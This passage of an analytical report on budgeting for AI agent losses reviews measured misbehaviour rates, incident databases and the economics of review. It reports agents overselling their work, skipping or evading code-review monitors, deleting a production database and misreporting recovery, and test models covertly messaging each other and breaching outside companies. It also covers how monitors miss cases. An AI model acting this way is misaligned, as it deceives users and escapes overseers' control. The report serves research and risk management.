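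A deployer still needs money to respond to the harms it forbids, because its prohibition may fail. It would then have to search its logs, warn the people affected and help them repair the damage. It can pay staff to do this without treating the harm as permitted. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send the warning after it recorded the Medicare breach internally, and the email then sat unread in a public inbox for another day and a half.

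## How often deployed agents misbehave

Any budget for agent errors needs an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Published rates range from almost one in three coding sessions to one in 120 million records of tests and training. Much of that gap comes from what people chose to count. A rate is of little use without a definition of misbehaviour, the number of sessions examined, and a rough estimate of how many cases the count missed. Catalogues of AI incidents cannot supply a rate because they do not record how many tasks went well.

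### Severe misbehaviour in coding sessions

In 2026 the research lab Transluce searched 8,600 coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. The first, which Transluce calls overselling, is giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the agent's evidence supports, for example by reporting a test it never ran. The second, monitor evasion, is weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who had agreed to share them, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

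Transluce rated a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one session, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got only blank replies, and wrote a list of product decisions that the user had never made. Transluce rated this as severe because the agent had invented everything, although the only result was a planning document that lasted until the user objected.

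The AI model Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against written rubrics. Another model had drafted the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and researchers rewrote them where necessary. The researchers tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that Claude Opus 5 rated severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest case for the agent in each severe finding and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

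Transluce designed these checks mainly to find false alarms, so its rates probably leave out some real cases. An agent that omits an inconvenient fact is harder to catch than one that states a falsehood, because the judge has to check the whole session to notice what is missing. The judge also had to treat doubtful cases as not severe. The rates may also include some cases that were not misbehavior, since some users kept working with agents that skipped reviews and may have been glad to save the time.

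One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, and without those cases the rate would be about 1 per cent. That user probably had so many cases because their instructions contained explicit rules about code review, whereas many other sessions had no review to evade. A deployer with strict rules could therefore record more misbehaviour than a careless one running the same agent.

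This concentration also makes the rate less certain. If the 8,600 sessions were independent, the sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way, but much of the result reflects one person's way of working. Transluce also warns against using its data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Lesser faults

Rates are much higher when studies count lesser faults. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of coding-agent use at Meta and found misbehaviour in 29 per cent. They drew up their categories by reading sessions that users disliked, then used an AI model to look for the same faults in the wider sample.

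| Fault | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated failures in using tools | 14.0% |
| Changes that nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Some sessions had more than one fault. Nanda and colleagues allowed up to a fifth of the model's findings to be false alarms. Their definition is also broader than most deployers would want for a loss budget. It includes agents stuck in a loop, which waste time and computing power without deleting anything or paying anyone.

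*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, and counted an episode of misbehaviour whenever a developer corrected the agent or complained. An AI model found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected nearly half of them because the log did not support them. That left 16,118, or 78 for every 100 sessions. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. The method misses any misbehaviour that developers did not notice, or fixed without comment.

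In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4 per cent involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of work not yet saved to the project's history.

The figure of 11 is sensitive to labelling errors. When Tang and colleagues compared the model's severity labels with those of experts, only 64 per cent matched. If one in a thousand of the episodes labelled as causing only wasted effort or lost trust had caused damage that was hard to reverse, the true number would be more than double. The study is also not independent of Transluce's, because 5,785 of its sessions came from SWE-chat.

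### What the developers of the models have found

OpenAI has monitored far more sessions than any of these researchers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company checked tens of millions of its own staff's coding agent sessions over five months. A monitor built on one of OpenAI's models read each agent's reasoning and actions after the session ended and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

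The rate is imprecise because the number of sessions is given only as "tens of millions". A thousand alerts would be 5 per 100,000 sessions if there were 20 million sessions, and 1.1 per 100,000 if there were 90 million. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately trying to provoke the agents, so the alert rate in ordinary work was lower.

OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but that test covers only misbehaviour people noticed. The monitor found no cases at the highest level, but the limit this places on the true rate depends heavily on the share of cases it could detect. If it caught everything, zero cases in 20 million sessions would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, with 95 per cent confidence. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would be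 about one in 670,000.

Anthropic's figures come from tests rather than ordinary deployment. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models also lacked the usual safeguards against misuse. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

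Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.4 to 6.2. If the true rate were 0.4, the chance of three or more incidents would be one in 40, as would the chance of three or fewer if the rate were 6.2. The interval assumes that incidents are independent and that the review found them all. The incidents involved six runs, so counting runs instead doubles the rate. But four of the six attacked the same company, which accidentally shared its name with the exercise's fictional target.

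In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging but weak evidence that no others remain, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in 16.

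Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added many more transcripts, not because the models had become safer between July and September. The initial scan did not select about 98 per cent of the added transcripts for review.

Neither rate is a good estimate for a deployer whose agents reconcile invoices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity exercises are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

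### Whether the rate is falling

A deployer also needs to know whether last year's rate is still a fair guide. Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether advanced AI systems are going wrong less often per unit of use, as road safety statistics count deaths per mile driven. They built separate indexes of incidents and usage for 2023 to 2025, and expressed each series as a multiple of its 2023 value where the data allowed.

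The incident index averages four series: publicly reported cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending, which counts double.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent. Incidents had roughly doubled each year, while usage had grown by about 350 per cent a year. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out one or two series at a time, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of 45 versions.

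They nonetheless question what the incident index measures, because it mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and unproven allegations. They suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine, and note that businesses have reasons to keep failures quiet. If the share of incidents that became public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have dropped just as far without any improvement in the technology. Most of the usage data also concern consumers rather than agents at work, and three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically.

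One of their comparisons uses two figures from the same company and shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 per cent. OpenAI may also have become better at detecting violations in that time, which would hide some of the improvement. But these figures mostly concern what people did with a chatbot, so they are little help in estimating how often agents exceed their instructions.

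Tang and colleagues offer better evidence for coding agents because they applied one definition throughout. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports are especially hard to count this way because a developer who believes a false report has no reason to object.

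Even a real fall in the rate may not reduce a deployer's losses. In Trout and colleagues' index, the ratio of incidents to usage fell, but usage grew so much that incidents still nearly quadrupled in two years.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Converting the figures to cases per 100,000 sessions, runs or transcripts shows how widely they vary.

| Source | What counts as a case | Cases per 100,000 |
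|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Anything a developer objected to | 78,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Any of four faults, including loops | 29,000 |
| Transluce | Severe monitor evasion | 1,900 |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage that was hard to reverse | 53 |
| OpenAI, as reported by Tarre | An alert of moderate severity | About 1 to 5 |
| Anthropic, July review | A break-in during a cybersecurity exercise | 2.1 |
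| Anthropic, September review | A break-in during any test or training run searched | 0.0008 |

Much of the spread comes from how studies define a case. Within the same sessions, Tang and colleagues' rate falls by a factor of almost 1,500 when only damage that was hard to reverse counts, rather than any objection. The unit also matters, because their typical session contained only a few messages from the developer, whereas each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

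The remaining differences come from three probabilities:

Reported rate = chance of an opportunity × chance that the agent takes it × chance that someone notices

How often agents misbehave depends heavily on how often they have the opportunity. When Anthropic recreated features of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. Break-ins were rare across millions of transcripts largely because few models had a similar opportunity. If one task in 10,000 gave an agent such an opportunity, the agent took it 30 per cent of the time, and a monitor detected half the cases, the reported rate would be 1.5 per 100,000 tasks. If the deployer then gave its agents wider permissions and opportunities became ten times as common, the rate would rise to 15 per 100,000 with no change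 in the model.

A deployer can correct its own count for the monitor's mistakes:

Estimated cases = alerts × share of alerts that are genuine ÷ share of genuine cases that the monitor catches

If a monitor raises 50 alerts, 80 per cent of them genuine, and catches 40 per cent of real cases, the estimate is 100 real cases. The catch rate is the hardest of these inputs to obtain. If staff read 1,000 sessions without alerts and find nothing wrong, they can conclude only that the monitor misses fewer than about 300 cases per 100,000 sessions, which is far too loose a limit for rare and serious misbehaviour. Planting known cases is a quicker way to measure the catch rate but may overstate it. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly in a test with agents that tried to sabotage code, but the company acknowledged that the test was in several respects easier than real use.

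### Why a rate of misbehaviour is not a rate of loss

Much misbehaviour never becomes a loss event, and none of these sources reports what its cases cost in money. Multiplying one of their rates by an average loss from elsewhere can give nonsense, because frequency and severity have to describe the same kind of event. At Meta's rate of 29 per cent, the hypothetical deployer with 240,000 tasks a year would have about 70,000 cases of misbehaviour. If oversight stopped nine in ten and the rest cost $5,000 each, its expected loss would be $35 million a year instead of $120,000. But the $5,000 average describes events that cost money, while most of Meta's cases were ignored instructions and failed tool calls. At the rate from Anthropic's wider search, the same deployer would expect one case in 500 years.

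Transluce's rates also need careful reading, because its rubrics score each session at its worst point. A false report counts even if the agent corrects it a few minutes later. This is sensible for studying conduct, but a prompt correction may have prevented any loss.

If the hypothetical deployer's developers objected as often as those in Tang and colleagues' sessions, and each objection took two minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, the corrections would cost about $376,000 a year, three times the expected loss. Most deployers already pay for this time through salaries, so they should include it when deciding whether an agent is worth using but leave it out of the reserve for losses.

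The low rate of lasting damage in those sessions also depended on the developers. Of the problems that the logs showed were resolved, the agent corrected only 3 per cent without prompting and 91 per cent after the developer objected. Agents run from the command line, often with more independence, affected external systems in 7.8 per cent of their damaging episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for agents inside a code editor. If the same agents work overnight with nobody there to object, more of their misbehaviour will probably end in a loss, even if they misbehave no more often.

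## What incident and loss databases reveal about the cost

None of the studies that measure how often agents misbehave also measures what the misbehaviour costs, so a deployer has to look elsewhere for cost data. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but few of the reports contain enough information to help estimate an average loss.

A useful loss record includes the dates, causes, gross losses and recoveries that banks already track, plus the exposure and the control that failed. For example, a record might describe an agent that paid a supplier's invoice twice.

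| Part | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Paid on 3 March, discovered on 17 March | Seeing trends, and how long losses stay hidden |
| Cause | The agent retried a payment after a slow response | Grouping losses that share a cause |
| Exposure | 20,000 payments that month | Calculating frequency |
| Gross loss | $9,000 | Estimating what the same error could cost next time |
| Recovery | The supplier returned $7,500 | Calculating what the deployer finally lost |
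| Control that failed | The check for duplicate invoices ignored retries | Deciding what to repair |

The gross loss and the recovery need separate entries because the next supplier may refuse to return the money. Public collections lack data on exposure.

### How four collections choose their entries

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Its editors record public allegations without deciding whether each one is true, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. On 21 September 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. That number is an identifier, not a total count of incidents.

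Five entries on that page show how little of the collection concerns agents. Two involved police officers who misused licence-plate readers to follow women, one involved a man arrested over AI-made sexual images, and one involved a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Only the fifth, in which an AI note-taker added false drug use to a patient's medical record, was an error by the AI itself. A count of new entries also does not show how many incidents happened that month, because one of the police cases had been in the local news in 2022 and the knife attack took place in 2024.

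By its own description, the AI Incident Database covers "public incidents" rather than all known ones. It logged 346 cases in 2025, according to a Cybernews count reported by TechRound, and deepfakes dominated.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that uses language models instead of editors to sort about 1,000 clusters of AI news a day. An "incident" is an event in which AI led to actual harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it plausibly could have. The page gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, which would make roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year. Either annual figure is at least ten times what the AI Incident Database logged in 2025, partly because the two collections have different rules.

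The monitor's timing makes it a poor source of cost figures. It gathers articles for four days after an event, and a language model writes the summary from three of them when the monitor creates the entry. Few deployers know the final cost of a loss that soon. The monitor may record later articles, which are more likely to give a figure, as a separate event and so count the same loss twice.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks shares of coverage. That share can fall while losses rise if other AI news grows faster than incident coverage.

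*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, is the only one of the four collections devoted to agents. In June 2026 it listed 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may reflect Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. METR chose only the most interesting cases from its tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

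METR grades severity by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which is close to recording the control that failed. The results are fairly reassuring. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, the grades don't measure cost, because an agent could hide a trivial shortcut very skilfully or openly delete a company's only database.

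VERIS comes closest to a proper loss record. The telecoms company Verizon devised this format for describing security incidents, and a public database uses it.

| Collection | What qualifies | Information on cost | Information on the failed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public allegations of harm or near harm | An amount, if a source gives one | Whatever the sources mention |
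| OECD monitor | News of actual or plausible harm | Type and severity of harm | Not among the details OECD lists |
| METR | An agent acting clearly against its user's intention | None | How much oversight would have stopped the agent |
| VERIS | Security incidents | Optional fields for amounts | An optional field |

A deployer could use the VERIS fields for its own records, but would need to add the number of tasks its agents completed. It would also need to record losses that are not security incidents, such as an excessive refund paid by an agent that misread a policy.

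### The RAND study of incidents and lawsuits

The most careful attempt to find a pattern in the public records is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published on 16 September 2026. (Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors.) They examined 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from a separate AI litigation database. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that 599 of the incidents (84 per cent) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. In 150 of the lawsuits (60 per cent), developers were accused of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly.

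That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, including every mistake by a company's own agent. Insurance brokers' clients that deploy AI "barely register" in the data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026).

The best-known cost in this field is unrelated to agents. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim over books it had used for training, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Averaged over 249 lawsuits, that payment alone would come to about $6 million per lawsuit. A deployer that based its budget on such an average would be including a risk that its supplier bears.

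Another count, by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, found more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, as reported in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Copyright and patent claims made up only 23 per cent of them, and the report concluded that deployers of other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk. Gallagher Re would benefit from demand for new AI policies, but the gap between 23 and 60 per cent mostly shows that the mix of lawsuits depends on who compiles the list.

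Few ordinary deployers appear in these records, for several reasons. A company whose agent deletes the company's files can sue only its supplier, whose contract probably limits the claim. A customer who receives a wrong invoice usually wants a corrected one rather than a lawsuit. Most companies have no duty to disclose either event.

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Allianz says this is because many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers are not yet set up to track them. An AI tool's part in a loss is also hard to trace if employees used it without approval. The head of Allianz's AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses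 "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but an insurer that sells cover has an incentive to think so, and claims would also be low if AI losses were still small.

### What selective reporting does to an average

News-based collections favour incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly, as Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild*. A budget based on these collections would therefore underestimate how often incidents occur and overestimate how severe they typically are.

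Suppose agents cause 1,000 loss events in a year. Of these, 990 cost $2,000 each and ten cost $500,000 each, so the true average loss is $6,980. Journalists report half of the large losses and only one of the small ones. The public record then contains six losses averaging $417,000, which makes losses look far rarer than they are and about 60 times as expensive.

The two errors don't cancel for a deployer that knows how often it has losses. If the hypothetical deployer with 24 loss events a year multiplied that number by the published average loss, it would expect to lose $10 million a year, when the true figure is about $168,000. Public cases are more useful as descriptions of what can go wrong. A deployer can check whether its own agents could fail in the same way, then estimate the cost from its own systems.

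### More reports of scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. To try to avoid the bias of news reports, they collected evidence that users had posted themselves. They searched X for posts that matched terms related to AI and scheming and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They scored the evidence out of nine, kept cases that scored at least five, and merged duplicates.

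Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 incidents from more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The count includes both scheming in the strict sense and related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. In some cases, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and their users lost important work. They found no catastrophic incidents.

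Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4 per cent, but this doesn't measure how often agents scheme, because the search terms selected posts complaining about or discussing such behaviour. The millions of uneventful sessions never appeared on X.

The number of incidents in the last month was 4.9 times the number in the first. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing public interest does not explain the whole increase. It still doesn't follow that agents became more likely to scheme, because

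Reports = sessions × chance of scheming per session × chance that a user posts evidence

If users became 1.7 times as likely to post evidence and sessions grew 2.9-fold, reports would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the agents. Sessions probably grew more slowly than that. At the pace Trout and colleagues measured for AI use in general between 2023 and 2025, usage would rise about 1.9-fold in five months, leaving a 1.5-fold increase in reports to explain. Agents may have become more inclined to scheme, or people may have switched from chatbots to agents, which have more opportunities to disobey. Posts on X are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a deployer could do so with its own logs because it knows how many sessions it ran.

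### Three famous cases without a loss figure

Even the best-documented incidents lack a cost figure. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had told it to make no changes, it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then found that he could. As with PocketOS, an early record of the incident would have missed the recovery. Replit's chief executive apologised, promised a refund and separated customers' test databases from their live ones. The case attracted attention because Lemkin described it on X. Neither he nor Replit put a figure on the loss.

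The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has a far more detailed record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws in July 2026, with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to work alone and offline, but they used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to leave one another messages and reach the internet. While looking for solutions to their test, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

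This case would be hard to enter in a loss database because it is unclear which dates to record and whether to count one event or two. An agent left the first message in Artifactory on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and later rebuilt Artifactory, which incidentally erased the messages, but those in charge did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. The agents had restored their message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face. Under the banks' rule that losses with one root cause form one event, the outage and the breach might count as a single event, and the repair after the outage would count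 as a failed control.

OpenAI's published summary lists much of what the company had to do, including hiring outside investigators, locking away the model and delaying training runs, but gives no costs. The only large figure being cited is the $100 million worth of computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI to help build cyber defences, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That was a request for future investment, so it is a poor guide to what Hugging Face lost.

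The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, was written by a language model. It mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident because there was "no indication of realized harm". A researcher who counted only incidents would miss it.

In the German wiki episode, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant website. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had considered the episode a case of misalignment, like others it had already shared, and not a security incident.

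This episode has no loss figure either, and its direct cost was probably small. Deleting the posts by hand, at ten seconds each and $60 an hour, would cost $3,000, and an administrator who could delete them in bulk would do it for much less. A loss database with a threshold like the banks' €20,000 would exclude the episode. Yet other deployers would want to know that a group of agents had taken over a public website, because the next site might not be dormant.

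After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment within weeks. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Publishing them is a real improvement on waiting for a journalist to call, but 19 is a count and not a frequency. The delay of several months also means that the most recent period will always look safer than it was. Insurers have a standard correction for late reports:

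Estimated cases = cases reported so far ÷ share normally reported by that age

If a deployer usually hears of 40 per cent of its losses within three months and has recorded 12 for the latest quarter, it should expect about 30 in total for that quarter. This correction requires a stable history of reporting delays, and a company that has just changed its monitoring or disclosure policy does not have one.

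### Pooled claims, confidential reports and mandatory disclosure

Three existing systems offer models for better records. The first is the anaesthetists' pooled claims files. From 1985, reviewers read insurers' closed files and entered each case on a standard form. By 1990 they had reviewed 1,541 claims and found that breathing problems accounted for about a third, and that most of the patients in those cases died or suffered brain damage. Better monitoring could have prevented many of these cases. No single hospital or insurer had seen enough cases to be sure of this.

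Insurers' files are especially useful for budgeting because they record actual payments. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, with common categories, from public reports and their own customers' records. They also suggest that insurers ask for a structured technical report before settling a major claim, to identify the cause and the control that failed. But the anaesthesia files covered only patients who made a claim and had no count of successful operations. Pooled AI claims would have the same gaps, and insurers would have trouble finding the relevant cases as long as they file AI losses under other headings.

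Aviation has a system for recording events that never become claims. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The arrangement excludes accidents and crimes. It works because NASA, which receives the reports, does not impose penalties. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous equivalent for AI.

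Such a system would suit incidents like the wiki episode and the near misses that deployers now keep to themselves. It would first need a definition of what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers actual harm and near misses, but notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed by July 2025. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often incidents occur, because their number depends on how willing people are to write them, as NASA warns about its own data.

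Mandatory disclosure would give the public some of the cost figures it now lacks for the worst incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend it for severe AI incidents and cite American rules on cyber attacks as a model. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and to describe its likely financial effect. A similar rule for AI incidents would not cover a small private company like PocketOS, and a large company could lose several million dollars to an agent without regarding the loss as material.

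European rules have a different gap. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm within fifteen. These reports go to officials, not the public. The Next Web also notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

None of the three systems records the number of successful tasks. Model developers come closest to having that number because they process their customers' sessions. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with developers to track each customer's usage. If insurers matched this usage to their claims, they could calculate how many claims agents cause per million tasks, but the figure would exclude unclaimed losses.

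## How much of the remaining misbehaviour more oversight could remove

A deployer that cannot find out what its agents' errors will cost can still try to prevent more of them. Very few errors are impossible to remove, but many are expensive to remove with human reviewers, who miss far more errors than most budgets assume. Automated review already catches some of these errors at lower cost.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

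Mathematics gives some support to the idea that some errors can never be removed. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof about any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He showed that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine, in finite time, whether it has that property. Staying within a refund limit is one such property, according to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026).

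*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the reason with a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe if it succeeds. The program is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. A perfect checker would have to determine whether a solution exists for every puzzle a computer could work on, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. Watching the program run doesn't settle the question either, because it might open the safe just after the observer stops watching.

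The theorem applies to agents because they write and run their own programs. Limits on an agent's memory and running time make a perfect check possible in theory, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that the check can still be too slow to be practical. If an agent remembers ten items with 1,000 possible values each, a checker that can only run the agent may have to examine about 10³⁰ situations.

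Rice's theorem does not set a minimum number of harmful actions, because it applies to a checker that must judge every program without ever approving a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. A deployer can use a checker that sometimes refuses harmless programs, as the Linux kernel does when it rejects extensions it cannot prove safe. The deployer can also avoid prediction altogether. For example, a payment service that keeps a running total of refunds can refuse one that would take an agent past $500, whatever program the agent wrote to request it.

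The hard cases also seem to be rare unless somebody creates them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and among those whose safety could be determined, watching for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. Real agents' programs are not random, but most are not written to defeat a checker either.

When an agent's actions are reversible, a deployer can let it act and then undo any harm. The command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, so a reviewer who sees only the command cannot judge it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in an isolated environment, showed an AI reviewer what it had changed, and restored the earlier state if the reviewer objected. Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of 682 tasks that invite coding agents to do harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent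 under six existing systems. On another 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rate was 7.8 per cent, compared with at least 35.3 per cent under the existing systems. The reviewer blocked only 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks.

More oversight could clearly have removed much of the misbehaviour that existing systems let through, although each system attempted each task only once and the method cannot undo a payment or unsend an email.

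Disagreement about what counts as an error may be harder to remove. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model judge 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. No monitor can satisfy both, although a deployer can reduce the disagreement by writing down what its agents are allowed to do.

### When to stop adding review

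Suppose a deployer reviews its riskiest tasks first, so that each further review avoids less loss than the one before. If C(n) is the cost of reviewing n tasks and L(n) is the expected loss that remains, the total cost is C(n) + L(n). Another review lowers the total as long as it costs less than the loss it avoids. The total is therefore lowest where

C′(n) = −L′(n)

which means that the next review would cost exactly as much as it saves.

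Xu and colleagues' rule applies the same test to each action. If each review costs the hypothetical deployer $4, the rule justifies checking only the tasks that touch production data, which carry an expected loss of $12.50 each, compared with about 26 cents for each of the others.

That calculation assumed that reviewers catch all the harm. If they catch only a share q of it, reviewing a production task saves q × $12.50, which covers the review's $4 cost only if q is at least 32 per cent.

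The calculation changes again if reviewers tire. An extra review then adds one chance to catch an error but makes the reviewer less careful with all the others. If v is the expected loss per task and q(n) is the share of harm caught at n reviews a day, the extra review saves

v × [q(n) + n × q′(n)]

where q′(n) is negative. Suppose one reviewer's catch rate starts at 90 per cent and falls by half a percentage point with each additional daily review.

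| Reviews a day | Share of harm caught | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | $200 | $80 | $120 |
| 58 | 61% | $442 | $232 | $210 |
| 90 | 45% | $506 | $360 | $146 |
| 116 | 32% | $464 | $464 | $0 |

The deployer should stop at 58 reviews a day. A manager who continued while the average review paid for itself would reach 116, doubling the cost and saving almost nothing extra. Beyond 90 reviews a day, each additional review increases the total harm that gets through, so it would be a mistake even if it were free. A deployer with moral reasons to spend more than the rule allows would therefore need more reviewers rather than more reviews from the same person.

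Turan found a similar pattern in a simulation. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64 to 72 per cent of all actions, depending on how many the reviewer could handle before tiring. With a capacity of 50, 22 per cent of dangerous actions got through at the best setting, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw everything. Turan assumed the rate at which attention declines rather than measuring it in real people, so the simulation shows only what fatigue could do.

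### What human and automated reviewers miss

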